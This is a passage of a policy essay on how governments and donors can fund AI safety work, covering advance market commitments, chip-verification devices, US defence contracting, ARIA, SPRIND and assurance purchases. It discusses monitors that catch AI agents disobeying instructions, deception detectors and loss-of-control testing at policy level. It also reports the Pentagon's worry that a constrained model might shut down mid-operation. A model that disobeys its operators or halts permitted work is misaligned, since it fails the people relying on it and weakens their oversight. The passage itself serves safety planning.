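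No country or disease offers a true comparison for the pneumococcal vaccine AMC. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design it, used the rotavirus vaccine as a comparison because Gavi bought it over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. This suggests that the AMC sped up coverage, but the two vaccines may have spread at different speeds for other reasons.

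The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so the obstacle was price rather than research. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund and faced no competitor until the end of 2019. They expanded only as far as their contracts required, and shortages between 2012 and 2014 left an estimated 26 million children without the vaccine.

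An evaluation that Gavi published after the scheme closed supports much of this. It found no evidence that the AMC had sped up the development of new vaccines, and little price competition. It did credit the AMC with faster uptake, larger supply and a switch to multi-dose vials, which are cheaper to ship and store. So the pilot is fair evidence that an AMC can expand the supply of an existing product. Kudymowa and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had tested whether an AMC could bring about research.

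A closer example is the US government's Covid-19 contract with Pfizer, which promised about $2 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues think the terms were sound because Pfizer signed while it still had a great deal left to invest. But demand for a vaccine was not in doubt during the pandemic.

### Carbon removal

Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal, borrowed the idea in 2022. Its name doesn't refer to frontier AI developers, although Google and Anthropic are both buyers. It began with $925 million from Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. In June 2026 its members added $915 million, bringing the total pledge to $1.8 billion.

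Frontier's *Progress* page showed $679 million in signed contracts in October 2026, for about 1.84 million tonnes of carbon removal. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5%. The page has no total for money paid. At the average contract price of $370 a tonne, the delivered tonnes would be worth about $34 million, but buyers have probably paid more, because some contracts are prepurchases, where they pay before delivery.

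A low delivery rate is normal at this stage because many contracts run for years. For example, Frontier arranged to pay the Canadian company NULIFE $44.2 million for 122,000 tonnes between 2026 and 2030 (Frontier, 2025). But Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026) reports that many suppliers were late or fell short of their contracts that year because of equipment problems, slow verification and waits for storage sites.

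Frontier's buyers examine each company and sign separate contracts, whereas the vaccine AMC made a standing offer to any company that met its standard. Frontier's approach lets buyers drop weak technologies as they learn, but it takes more expert time and gives unknown companies less certainty.

Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) says the field has grown from about a dozen companies to hundreds since 2022. It is hard to say how much of that growth Frontier caused, because XPRIZE Carbon Removal ran over much of the same period and Microsoft was a far larger customer. According to CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026), companies had bought credits for 49 million tonnes, and Microsoft bought about 37 million of those. Frontier's contracts come to less than 4% of the total. Microsoft has since told some suppliers that it is pausing purchases,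 which is a serious problem for a market with one dominant buyer.

### A refrigerator without enough buyers

Whirlpool won the refrigerator prize but never collected it. Most of the money depended on sales, so the prize tested demand somewhat as an AMC does. Williams explains that electric utilities sponsored the prize, that Whirlpool won on technical grounds in 1993, and that many people blamed the refrigerator's high price for its disappointing sales.

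The test protected the sponsors from paying for a machine that too few households wanted, but it was harsher than it needed to be. The $30 million purse equals $120 for each of the 250,000 refrigerators the winner had to sell. If the sponsors had paid that amount on every sale, as in the vaccine scheme, a company that sold half as many would still have earned $15 million. An all-or-nothing target is especially risky for an outside team selling to frontier developers, because one large customer's decision could determine whether the team gets anything.

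### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

The British government has used an AMC for AI hardware, though not for safety. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* describes an early version, in which the science secretary, Liz Kendall, offered £100 million as a "first customer" for chips that run trained AI models. The chips had to meet set performance standards, and the offer was modelled on the government's purchase of Covid vaccines.

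The sum had grown by June 2026. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £750 million for a national supercomputer. Of that, £400 million is for chips, including a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel ones. The computer is due in 2030, according to IT Brief UK. In December the government awarded £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, whose systems will go into the national research computing service (EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026)).

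This is closer to an early order from chosen suppliers than to the vaccine AMC. The government is both the buyer and the owner of the computer, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone else to buy. Nearly all of the £150 million is now committed, so little would be left for a fourth company that met the standard next year. The announcement stresses the 450 jobs that ministers expect the contracts to create.

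The arrangement could still be useful for safety, because a government buying chips for its own data centres can add a requirement, such as a way to prove what the chips are running, without waiting for a law. The government could try this with the other £250 million of the chip budget.

### Buyer, unit and certifier

Two proposals from 2026 apply AMCs directly to AI safety. In the first, Delaney suggests a commitment to buy a set number of devices that would restrict a data centre to running finished models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for fitting data centres with such devices. The second proposal covers interpretability tools, outside audits and secure computing clusters. Donors would top up the price when an approved developer used a product that met the standard, until a fixed sum ran out.

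Whether either would work depends on who buys the product, what counts as one unit and who certifies it.

| | Chip-use device | Independent audit | Alignment method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely buyer | Governments, or data centre owners under an agreement | Developers, their insurers or large customers | No obvious one, since developers can copy a published method |
| Unit | One device, installed and working | One finished audit of one model | Perhaps one developer using the method for a year |
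| Certifier | A laboratory that tries to defeat the device | A body that approves auditors and checks their work | Nobody yet |
| Nearest case | A vaccine still in development | A vaccine short of factories | None |

An advance market commitment best suits the device for detecting training runs. Engineers can count devices, and a standard could require each one to detect nearly all training runs, barely slow the chips and survive several months of attack by a hired team. The commitment's cap on later prices would also matter if a treaty required the devices and only one company made them, because that company could otherwise charge almost anything.

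Somebody independent would have to write the standard. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with nearly finished products lobby for specifications that suit them and exclude their rivals. The standard would also have to allow for new chips, or the sponsors might get 1,000 devices for hardware that data centres had stopped using.

Audits already exist, so an advance market commitment would mainly encourage auditors to hire and train people. A $50 million fund could add $500,000 to the fee for each of the first 100 audits, with shares of the fund reserved for firms that promised to hire more staff. The subsidy would not stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, so the sponsors would need to assign auditors themselves and require them to publish their findings.

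Advance market commitments hardly suit alignment methods. Once somebody has published a method, copying it costs nothing, so there is no quantity to buy and no later price to cap. Sponsors could instead pay the inventor, say, $20 million for each frontier developer that used the method for a year, which would reward use and not just a demonstration. But developers can adopt a method that doesn't work, particularly if it is cheap and looks responsible, so sponsors would still need a standard for judging whether it works, and nobody yet knows how to write one.

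Demand is also a less reliable sign of a product's value for safety devices than for vaccines. A country that turns down a vaccine has probably judged that it isn't worth having, but a data centre owner may reject a verification device because it works. The device benefits the rivals and governments that want reassurance, so they should pay the customer's contribution. A government that relied on the readings would have good reason to refuse a device that an operator could fool.

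### What the device would cost

Suppose customers will pay only the $50,000 production cost of each device, so the sponsors must cover the whole margin. With 1,000 certain sales, they must promise $200 million. They would pay only after a success, so their expected cost is $60 million, the same as the development budget. The required promise rises quickly under less favorable assumptions.

| Assumption | Total margin promised | Margin per device |
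|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 devices are sure to sell | $200m | $200,000 |
| Two equally good teams try, and a lottery decides if both succeed | $235m | $235,000 |
| Payment comes after three years, and investors want 15% a year | $304m | $304,000 |
| There is only a 25% chance that data centres will take the devices | $800m | $800,000 |

A second team raises the chance of getting a device from 30% to 51% if the two approaches are independent, but it also doubles the expected cost to $120 million. Kremer and colleagues see a similar trade-off for distant products, where saving money for later entrants weakens the reward for being first. The vaccine scheme reserved some of its fund for later entrants because its sponsors wanted competition to hold prices down.

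Sponsors who are unsure of the right price should probably err on the high side. In one of Kremer and colleagues' calculations, paying $3.50 for the vaccine was better than paying $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. That threshold depends on what else the savings could have bought. The same reasoning applies to a device only if it is worth far more than it costs, which is easier to show for a vaccine.

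### Would anyone install it?

The main objection to safety AMCs, reflected in the last row of the table, is that no law requires data centres to carry these devices, and a subsidy does little for an owner who doesn't want to be watched. The earlier cases mostly support this objection. Governments wanted the vaccine, an organisation was ready to pay most of the bill, and Gavi's evaluation considered it plausible that demand would have been high without an AMC. The refrigerator had no large payer and too few willing households. Frontier wrote in January 2026 that its greatest worry was whether demand would keep up with its suppliers. Its new contracts require "a clear line of sight to robust, long-term demand", which for carbon removal mostly means government policy.

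But waiting for the law has a drawback too, because governments are unlikely to require a device that nobody has built or to sign a treaty they can't check. Frontier argues similarly that carbon removal policy takes years and that corporate buyers can keep suppliers going until it arrives. It lists nine places, including Denmark, Japan and the European Union, that have passed laws creating demand for carbon removal. Those laws may have come anyway, so they are weak evidence that early purchases lead to policy.

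Sponsors can deal with part of the problem by changing who bears the risk. If they pay only for installed devices and there is a 25% chance of demand, they have to pledge $800 million, and the supplier may still think the odds too poor. If they promise to buy all 1,000 devices that pass the test, whether or not anyone installs them, they need to pledge $250 million, including production costs. The average bill rises only from $60 million to $75 million, but if the project succeeds, there is a three-in-four chance that the sponsors will own devices nobody wants to install.

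A partial guarantee may be more sensible. If public data centres agreed in advance to take the first 200 devices, the margin needed on each would fall from $800,000 to $500,000. Installing those 200 would also show whether the devices work outside a laboratory, which lawmakers and private owners would want to know before the rest were installed.

Developers could also each promise to install the devices if their main competitors did the same. Google and Anthropic have already committed money in advance to carbon removal, so they are familiar with AMCs. But installing the devices, unlike buying carbon removal, would expose their own work to inspection, and a promise to install them would need a penalty for backing out. Without public buyers or binding promises, sponsors would do better to pay for a prototype through a contract with milestones, and offer the larger commitment once somebody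 has agreed to use the result.

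## How can governments contract for safety research they cannot fully specify?

A contract with milestones lets a government start work before anyone can describe the finished product. Ordinary procurement doesn't, because an agency normally lists its requirements before it invites bids, then picks the best offer that meets them. This works much better for buying vans than for buying a way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users. If the agency guesses at the requirements, it may be stuck with them. In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, warned that weapons programmes can get locked into rigid requirements that cause delays.

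Ordinary procurement rules also favour companies that already know them. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that newcomers to defence work worry about who will own their intellectual property, how long an award will take and the special accounting system they would need. A five-person safety group would have the same worries, and no legal department to help with them.

### Agreements outside the standard rules

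Since 1989 Congress has let parts of the US Department of Defense sign "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from the standard federal purchasing rules, so the two sides can write the terms from scratch. Section 4021 of the relevant law covers research and section 4022 covers prototypes, which can include a proof of concept or a new use of a commercial product. A 2017 provision, reprinted in govinfo's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, requires the defence secretary to establish a preference for such agreements in suitable research and prototyping programmes.

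Suppose a defence agency wants a monitor that notices when an AI agent on its network disobeys instructions.

1. The agency describes the problem and invites ideas. It can ask for short presentations instead of long written bids, which the Space Force says helped to cut two or three months from a selection it had expected to take five.
2. It checks that the project meets one of four legal conditions. The easiest for a safety group is that a nonprofit research institution, or a company that doesn't normally do defence work, takes part. The others involve small firms, cost sharing or special approval.
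3. The two sides negotiate the work, the tests, the payments and the rights to the results.
4. If the prototype succeeds and the agency chose the supplier competitively, it can order more without holding another competition. The prospect of that order is part of the supplier's reward.

Spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in the 2016 financial year to more than $18 billion in 2024, but the results are much less clear. GAO found that the Pentagon does not know how many prototypes led to production. For 2023, the Pentagon had reported 48 standard production contracts that grew out of prototype agreements, but only seven were actually standard production contracts.

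The flexibility seems most useful early in a project. Of 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said standard contracts gave them a better view of the supplier's costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. A safety agency could similarly use loose terms while the design of a monitor is uncertain and stricter ones when it orders the monitor in large quantities.

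### Small awards in three phases

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) is an older American route open only to small companies. Federal agencies with outside research budgets of at least $100 million must set aside 3.2% of that money for it. Eleven agencies take part, and they committed $4.4 billion in the 2022 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

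In Phase I of the SBIR program, a company tests whether an idea is feasible, usually for no more than about $300,000. Phase II pays for further development and a demonstration, typically up to about $2 million. Phase III has no SBIR money, so the company has to find a private customer or a government contract funded from another budget. Agencies can award that contract without a new competition.

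The university group in the earlier examples needed $700,000 for six months, so a Phase I award would cover less than half of its costs. The group also couldn't apply directly, because it isn't a company. A related programme, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), pays for joint projects between small companies and research institutions, but it receives only 0.45% of research budgets.

The SBIR and STTR programmes lost their legal authority on 30 September 2025. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) reports that new awards stopped across the government until President Trump signed a renewal on 13 April 2026, which extended the programmes to 30 September 2031. The lapse lasted more than six months, while open-weight models trail closed ones by about four, so a safety company waiting for Phase II funding could have found its prototype out of date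 before the money arrived.

The renewal also created awards of up to $30 million for companies that have already received a Phase II award. Each company must match its award dollar for dollar with new private capital or other federal funds. A firm that sells audits to banks might raise the matching funds, but a group that gives its safety method away would have little to offer investors.

### Evidence from companies that just missed out

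SBIR has better causal evidence than most prizes in this field because agencies rank their applicants. Economists can therefore compare companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should be similar apart from the award.

In a 2017 study of Energy Department competitions, Sabrina Howell found that a first award of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. Second awards of about $1 million had no clear effect on venture funding. The first award seems to have worked by paying for a proof of concept that investors could judge. For a safety funder, this favours many small first contracts over a few large later ones, at least where private investors might fund the later work.

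*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) tested how tightly the government should specify what it wants by comparing two kinds of Air Force competition. The Air Force traditionally asked small companies for very specific things, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The study covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won a Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the ranking of the scores decided who won, so a company near the cutoff could hardly have manipulated its position.

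| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Later defence contract outside SBIR | About 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital | About 7% | +12 points |
| At least one patent | About 11% | +8.9 points |
| A highly original patent | About 4% | +7 points |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It did make a company more likely to win more SBIR awards, which suggests that the narrow topics were supporting companies that specialize in applying for them.

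Howell and colleagues give several reasons to think that openness itself contributed to the difference, beyond attracting younger companies with fewer defence contracts. Younger and smaller companies did not account for the result. Open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to the conventional competitions, and conventional awards did lead to more patenting when their topics were less specific.

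One of the four economists worked for the Air Force, but the study's design leaves little room for bias. Applying the result to AI safety is harder. Patents and investment are signs that a company has something to sell, but they are poor measures of a public good. The programme also worked partly by letting companies adapt commercial products for a very large potential customer. An open topic on AI monitoring could attract security firms with relevant tools, but it would do less for theorists.

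### Paying a rocket company in instalments

NASA used milestone payments to get cargo to the International Space Station after it decided to retire the Space Shuttle. In 2006 it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million. NASA said what it needed to move, and the companies designed the rockets and spacecraft. Each payment was a fixed amount and depended on a stated result, such as a design review, an engine test or a flight. The companies had to raise the rest of the money themselves.

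Rocketplane Kistler missed its milestone for raising private money. NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million, then offered $170 million to Orbital Sciences. SpaceX delivered its first cargo in 2012 and Orbital in 2013. By then, NASA had increased the payments to $396 million for SpaceX and $288 million for Orbital. Even so, NASA's cost model suggested that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in the traditional way would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion, compared with the roughly $300 million that SpaceX reported spending. That range is wide, but the saving looks large even at the low end.

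Much of the saving comes from stopping early. In the earlier example, a device that monitors AI chips cost $60 million to develop and had a 30% chance of success. Suppose the first $10 million of work would show whether the approach was hopeless, and that half the time it would be. A sponsor who stopped in those cases would spend $35 million on average for the same 30% chance, so each success would cost about $117 million instead of $200 million. A company working toward a purchase commitment could also stop there, but it would have to pay the first $10 million itself.

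NASA had two advantages that a safety funder often lacks. An engine test is hard to fake, and NASA was going to need the deliveries anyway. It signed delivery contracts worth about $3.5 billion in 2008, years before either company reached the station. For alignment theory, a sponsor could pay for a draft, a review or a seminar, but none of those would show that the theory was right, so the contract would be closer to a grant with reporting dates.

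### What the Pentagon bought from frontier developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) describes their purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows", systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for a range of military missions. It mentions no safety tests, audits or research on oversight. The Pentagon was plainly buying capability, though confidential terms might require some testing.

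The $200 million figure is also a poor guide to spending. OpenAI's award was a prototype agreement under the flexible rules. By March 2026, the Pentagon had committed just under $2 million to it, about 1% of the ceiling, and had extended the work to June 2027, according to federal records collected in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*.

The safety terms in these deals came mainly from the developers. OpenAI said its contract required the Pentagon to follow the company's usage policies, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. Similar limits led to a serious dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

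After months of failed negotiations, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain in March 2026. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority called the Pentagon's decision reasonable, accepting its concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic has asked the Washington court to reconsider.

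Whoever is right about the law, the case shows a risk in having defence agencies pay for safety. An agency may want a model to be reliable and secure but still object to a restriction that the developer considers a safeguard. Other suppliers may also hesitate to insist on such restrictions, since the company says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business.

### ARIA stops its largest award

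Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives programme directors money and wide freedom to choose projects. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build AI systems whose actions come with a mathematical proof of safety. A "gatekeeper" would check each proposed action against a written specification and a model of the world, and block it if the proof failed.

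Nobody could have fully specified this research at the start, so ARIA divided the work. In one part, it paid mathematicians to develop languages for describing the world and the safety rules. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended output as a single dissertation-length definition of these languages, which specifies the form of the result but not its content. A public agency can therefore fund theory without a test for the result if it trusts the researchers.

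The machine learning part had two stages. Up to five teams would share £1 million to prepare full proposals over three and a half months, and one nonprofit would then receive £18 million (ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025)). ARIA cancelled the second stage in autumn 2025, shortly before applications closed. The programme director, David Dalrymple, says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop. He had already thought it likely that no applicant would win.

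ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. If it had promised the same sum as a prize, it might have had to pay for something the industry was about to produce anyway. Instead, it spent at most £1 million finding this out. But the teams had prepared for a competition that ARIA then cancelled, and some may hesitate to apply to ARIA again.

The pivot also changed the programme's purpose. ARIA now wants AI systems to help write critical software, such as firewalls, with machine-checked proofs that it is secure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* gives a second reason for the change, which is that countries had become less likely to agree in time on using a gatekeeper. Secure firewalls are valuable, and results should come sooner. But proving that a firewall has a stated property is a much better-defined task than guaranteeing the behaviour of a general AI system, so the change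 is an example of how contracts, like prizes, can shift toward goals that people know how to check.

Teams on the new projects work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each system they verify. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and reserves the right to fund nobody, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. That schedule suits a fast-moving field better than a three-year specification, although it gives applicants little certainty.

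### Germany's knockout competition

SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, combines contract-style payments with a contest. Its *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) describes a €125 million competition to create European laboratories that can rival the leading developers. Teams are paid while they work, and fewer remain after each review.

| Stage | Teams | Maximum new money per team | Maximum cost of stage |
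|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from July 2026 | 10 | €3m | €30m |
| 2 | Up to 6 | €8m | €48m |
| 3, ending autumn 2028 | Up to 3 | €15.5m | €46.5m |

Keeping all ten teams to the end would cost €265 million, more than twice as much as eliminating some at each review. SPRIND takes no share in the companies, and a team eliminated at the first review can still have received €3 million, so groups without savings can take part. The first review is due in February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the jury can distinguish teams that are starting slowly from those whose approach won't work.

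SPRIND is mostly buying capability. To qualify, a team had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in an area such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to learn continuously. Juror Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute said in SPRIND's *There's a window of two or three years* (2026) that teams treating safety as "a regulatory afterthought" would struggle to convince the jury. Her warning may have influenced which teams were chosen, but it is much weaker than making payment conditional on safety. SPRIND could still make each later stage depend on an outside safety evaluation. A small part of the €94.5 million for those stages would cover the evaluations.

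A safety agency could use the same structure to pay ten teams to develop different ways of supervising AI agents, then have independent attackers help decide which six continue. The first review would again be the hard part, because a method that looks weak after seven months may be the one that works on stronger models.

### Buying the tests themselves

Governments have also directly bought AI assurance, meaning tests and evidence about whether a system is safe enough to use. These purchases are generally smaller than purchases of AI capability, and the buyers usually specify only the questions to be answered.

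| Buyer | Purchase | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2022 | A list of approved suppliers for testing AI systems | 79 suppliers, ceiling of $249m |
| Pentagon, 2024 | A framework from Scale AI for testing language models | One-year contract |
| Pentagon, 2024 | A trial of medical chatbots with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence | More than 200 testers |
| European AI Office, 2025 | Technical help with assessing risks from general-purpose models | €9.08m in six lots |

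In the Pentagon's medical trial, clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on tasks such as summarising patient notes, and reported more than 800 possible flaws and biases. The Pentagon could state the setting, recruit people who knew the work and pay for a systematic search, even though it could not have listed those flaws in advance. This is a good way to buy safety research when nobody knows what will go wrong.

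The European tender is more relevant to frontier safety. Its lots cover risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and the winners help the AI Office model these risks and build tests for them. Because the office enforces European law on AI, it can use the results and has some power to demand information from developers.

Neither the $249 million ceiling on the Pentagon's testing arrangement nor the $800 million in ceilings for the four frontier developers is a reliable measure of how much the Pentagon cares about assurance. Actual spending can be far below a ceiling, as OpenAI's award shows, and the testing arrangement covers every kind of military AI, including ordinary image recognition.

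### What a contract can demand

The strongest reason to use a contract is access, which a prize sponsor can't give to every entrant. An agency buying an unreleased model can make inspection a condition of the sale. It could require the developer to give named evaluators access, keep old versions available for repeat tests and report serious failures within a few days. The developer can refuse, so this works best when the agency is a large customer or several developers want the contract.

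A contract can also keep information confidential. Section 4021, as published by govinfo, exempts certain information from public disclosure for five years. A developer may be more willing to explain its defences if competitors and attackers can't request the documents. But this can keep research intended as a public good private for most of its useful life. The agreement should therefore specify from the start what the supplier will publish, such as the testing method and overall results, and what it will withhold.

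Maintenance matters more in AI than in most fields. A $10 million prize might buy a deception detector that works on the models of 2026, but the winner would have no obligation to update it for later models. For the same sum, an agency could pay $4 million for development and $500,000 for each of 12 quarterly updates. It could check each time that the detector works on the newest models, and stop paying if an update failed.

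### Capture, lock-in and weak oversight

A supplier that maintains the only working detector is also hard to replace. Follow-on orders without competition save time but strengthen its position. Large sums can be at stake. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, then ran into technical problems and delays. By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and planned to hold a new competition, according to GAO. An AI agency can limit its dependence on one supplier by owning the test data, requiring documentation good enough for another team to take over, and paying a second supplier to keep developing a rival method.

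Rules meant for newcomers may also benefit large companies. Microsoft counts as a "nontraditional" defence contractor. From 2021 to 2024, agreements with significant nontraditional participation received about 94% of the money, but the Pentagon doesn't know how much of it reached the nontraditional companies themselves. Ten recipients received 57% of the total, although four of them pass most of their share on to their members. Only a few companies can supply a frontier AI model, so an agency may come to rely on the same developers for models, technical advice and evidence that the models are safe.

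Oversight has weakened while the use of fast-track routes has grown. The Pentagon's independent test office lost most of its staff after a May 2025 reorganisation cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one fast-track route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Britain accepted a similar trade-off when it created ARIA and exempted it from freedom of information law. ARIA has voluntarily explained its change of course in unusual detail.

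An agency in a hurry to use a system is a poor judge of whether the system is ready. A body that does not need the system to pass, such as a safety institute or a regulator, should therefore control the assurance budget, and the evaluators should report to that body instead of the developer or the military user. A small central fund would also protect the evaluators from a dispute like Anthropic's, since a defence department angry about a restriction could not cancel their contract.
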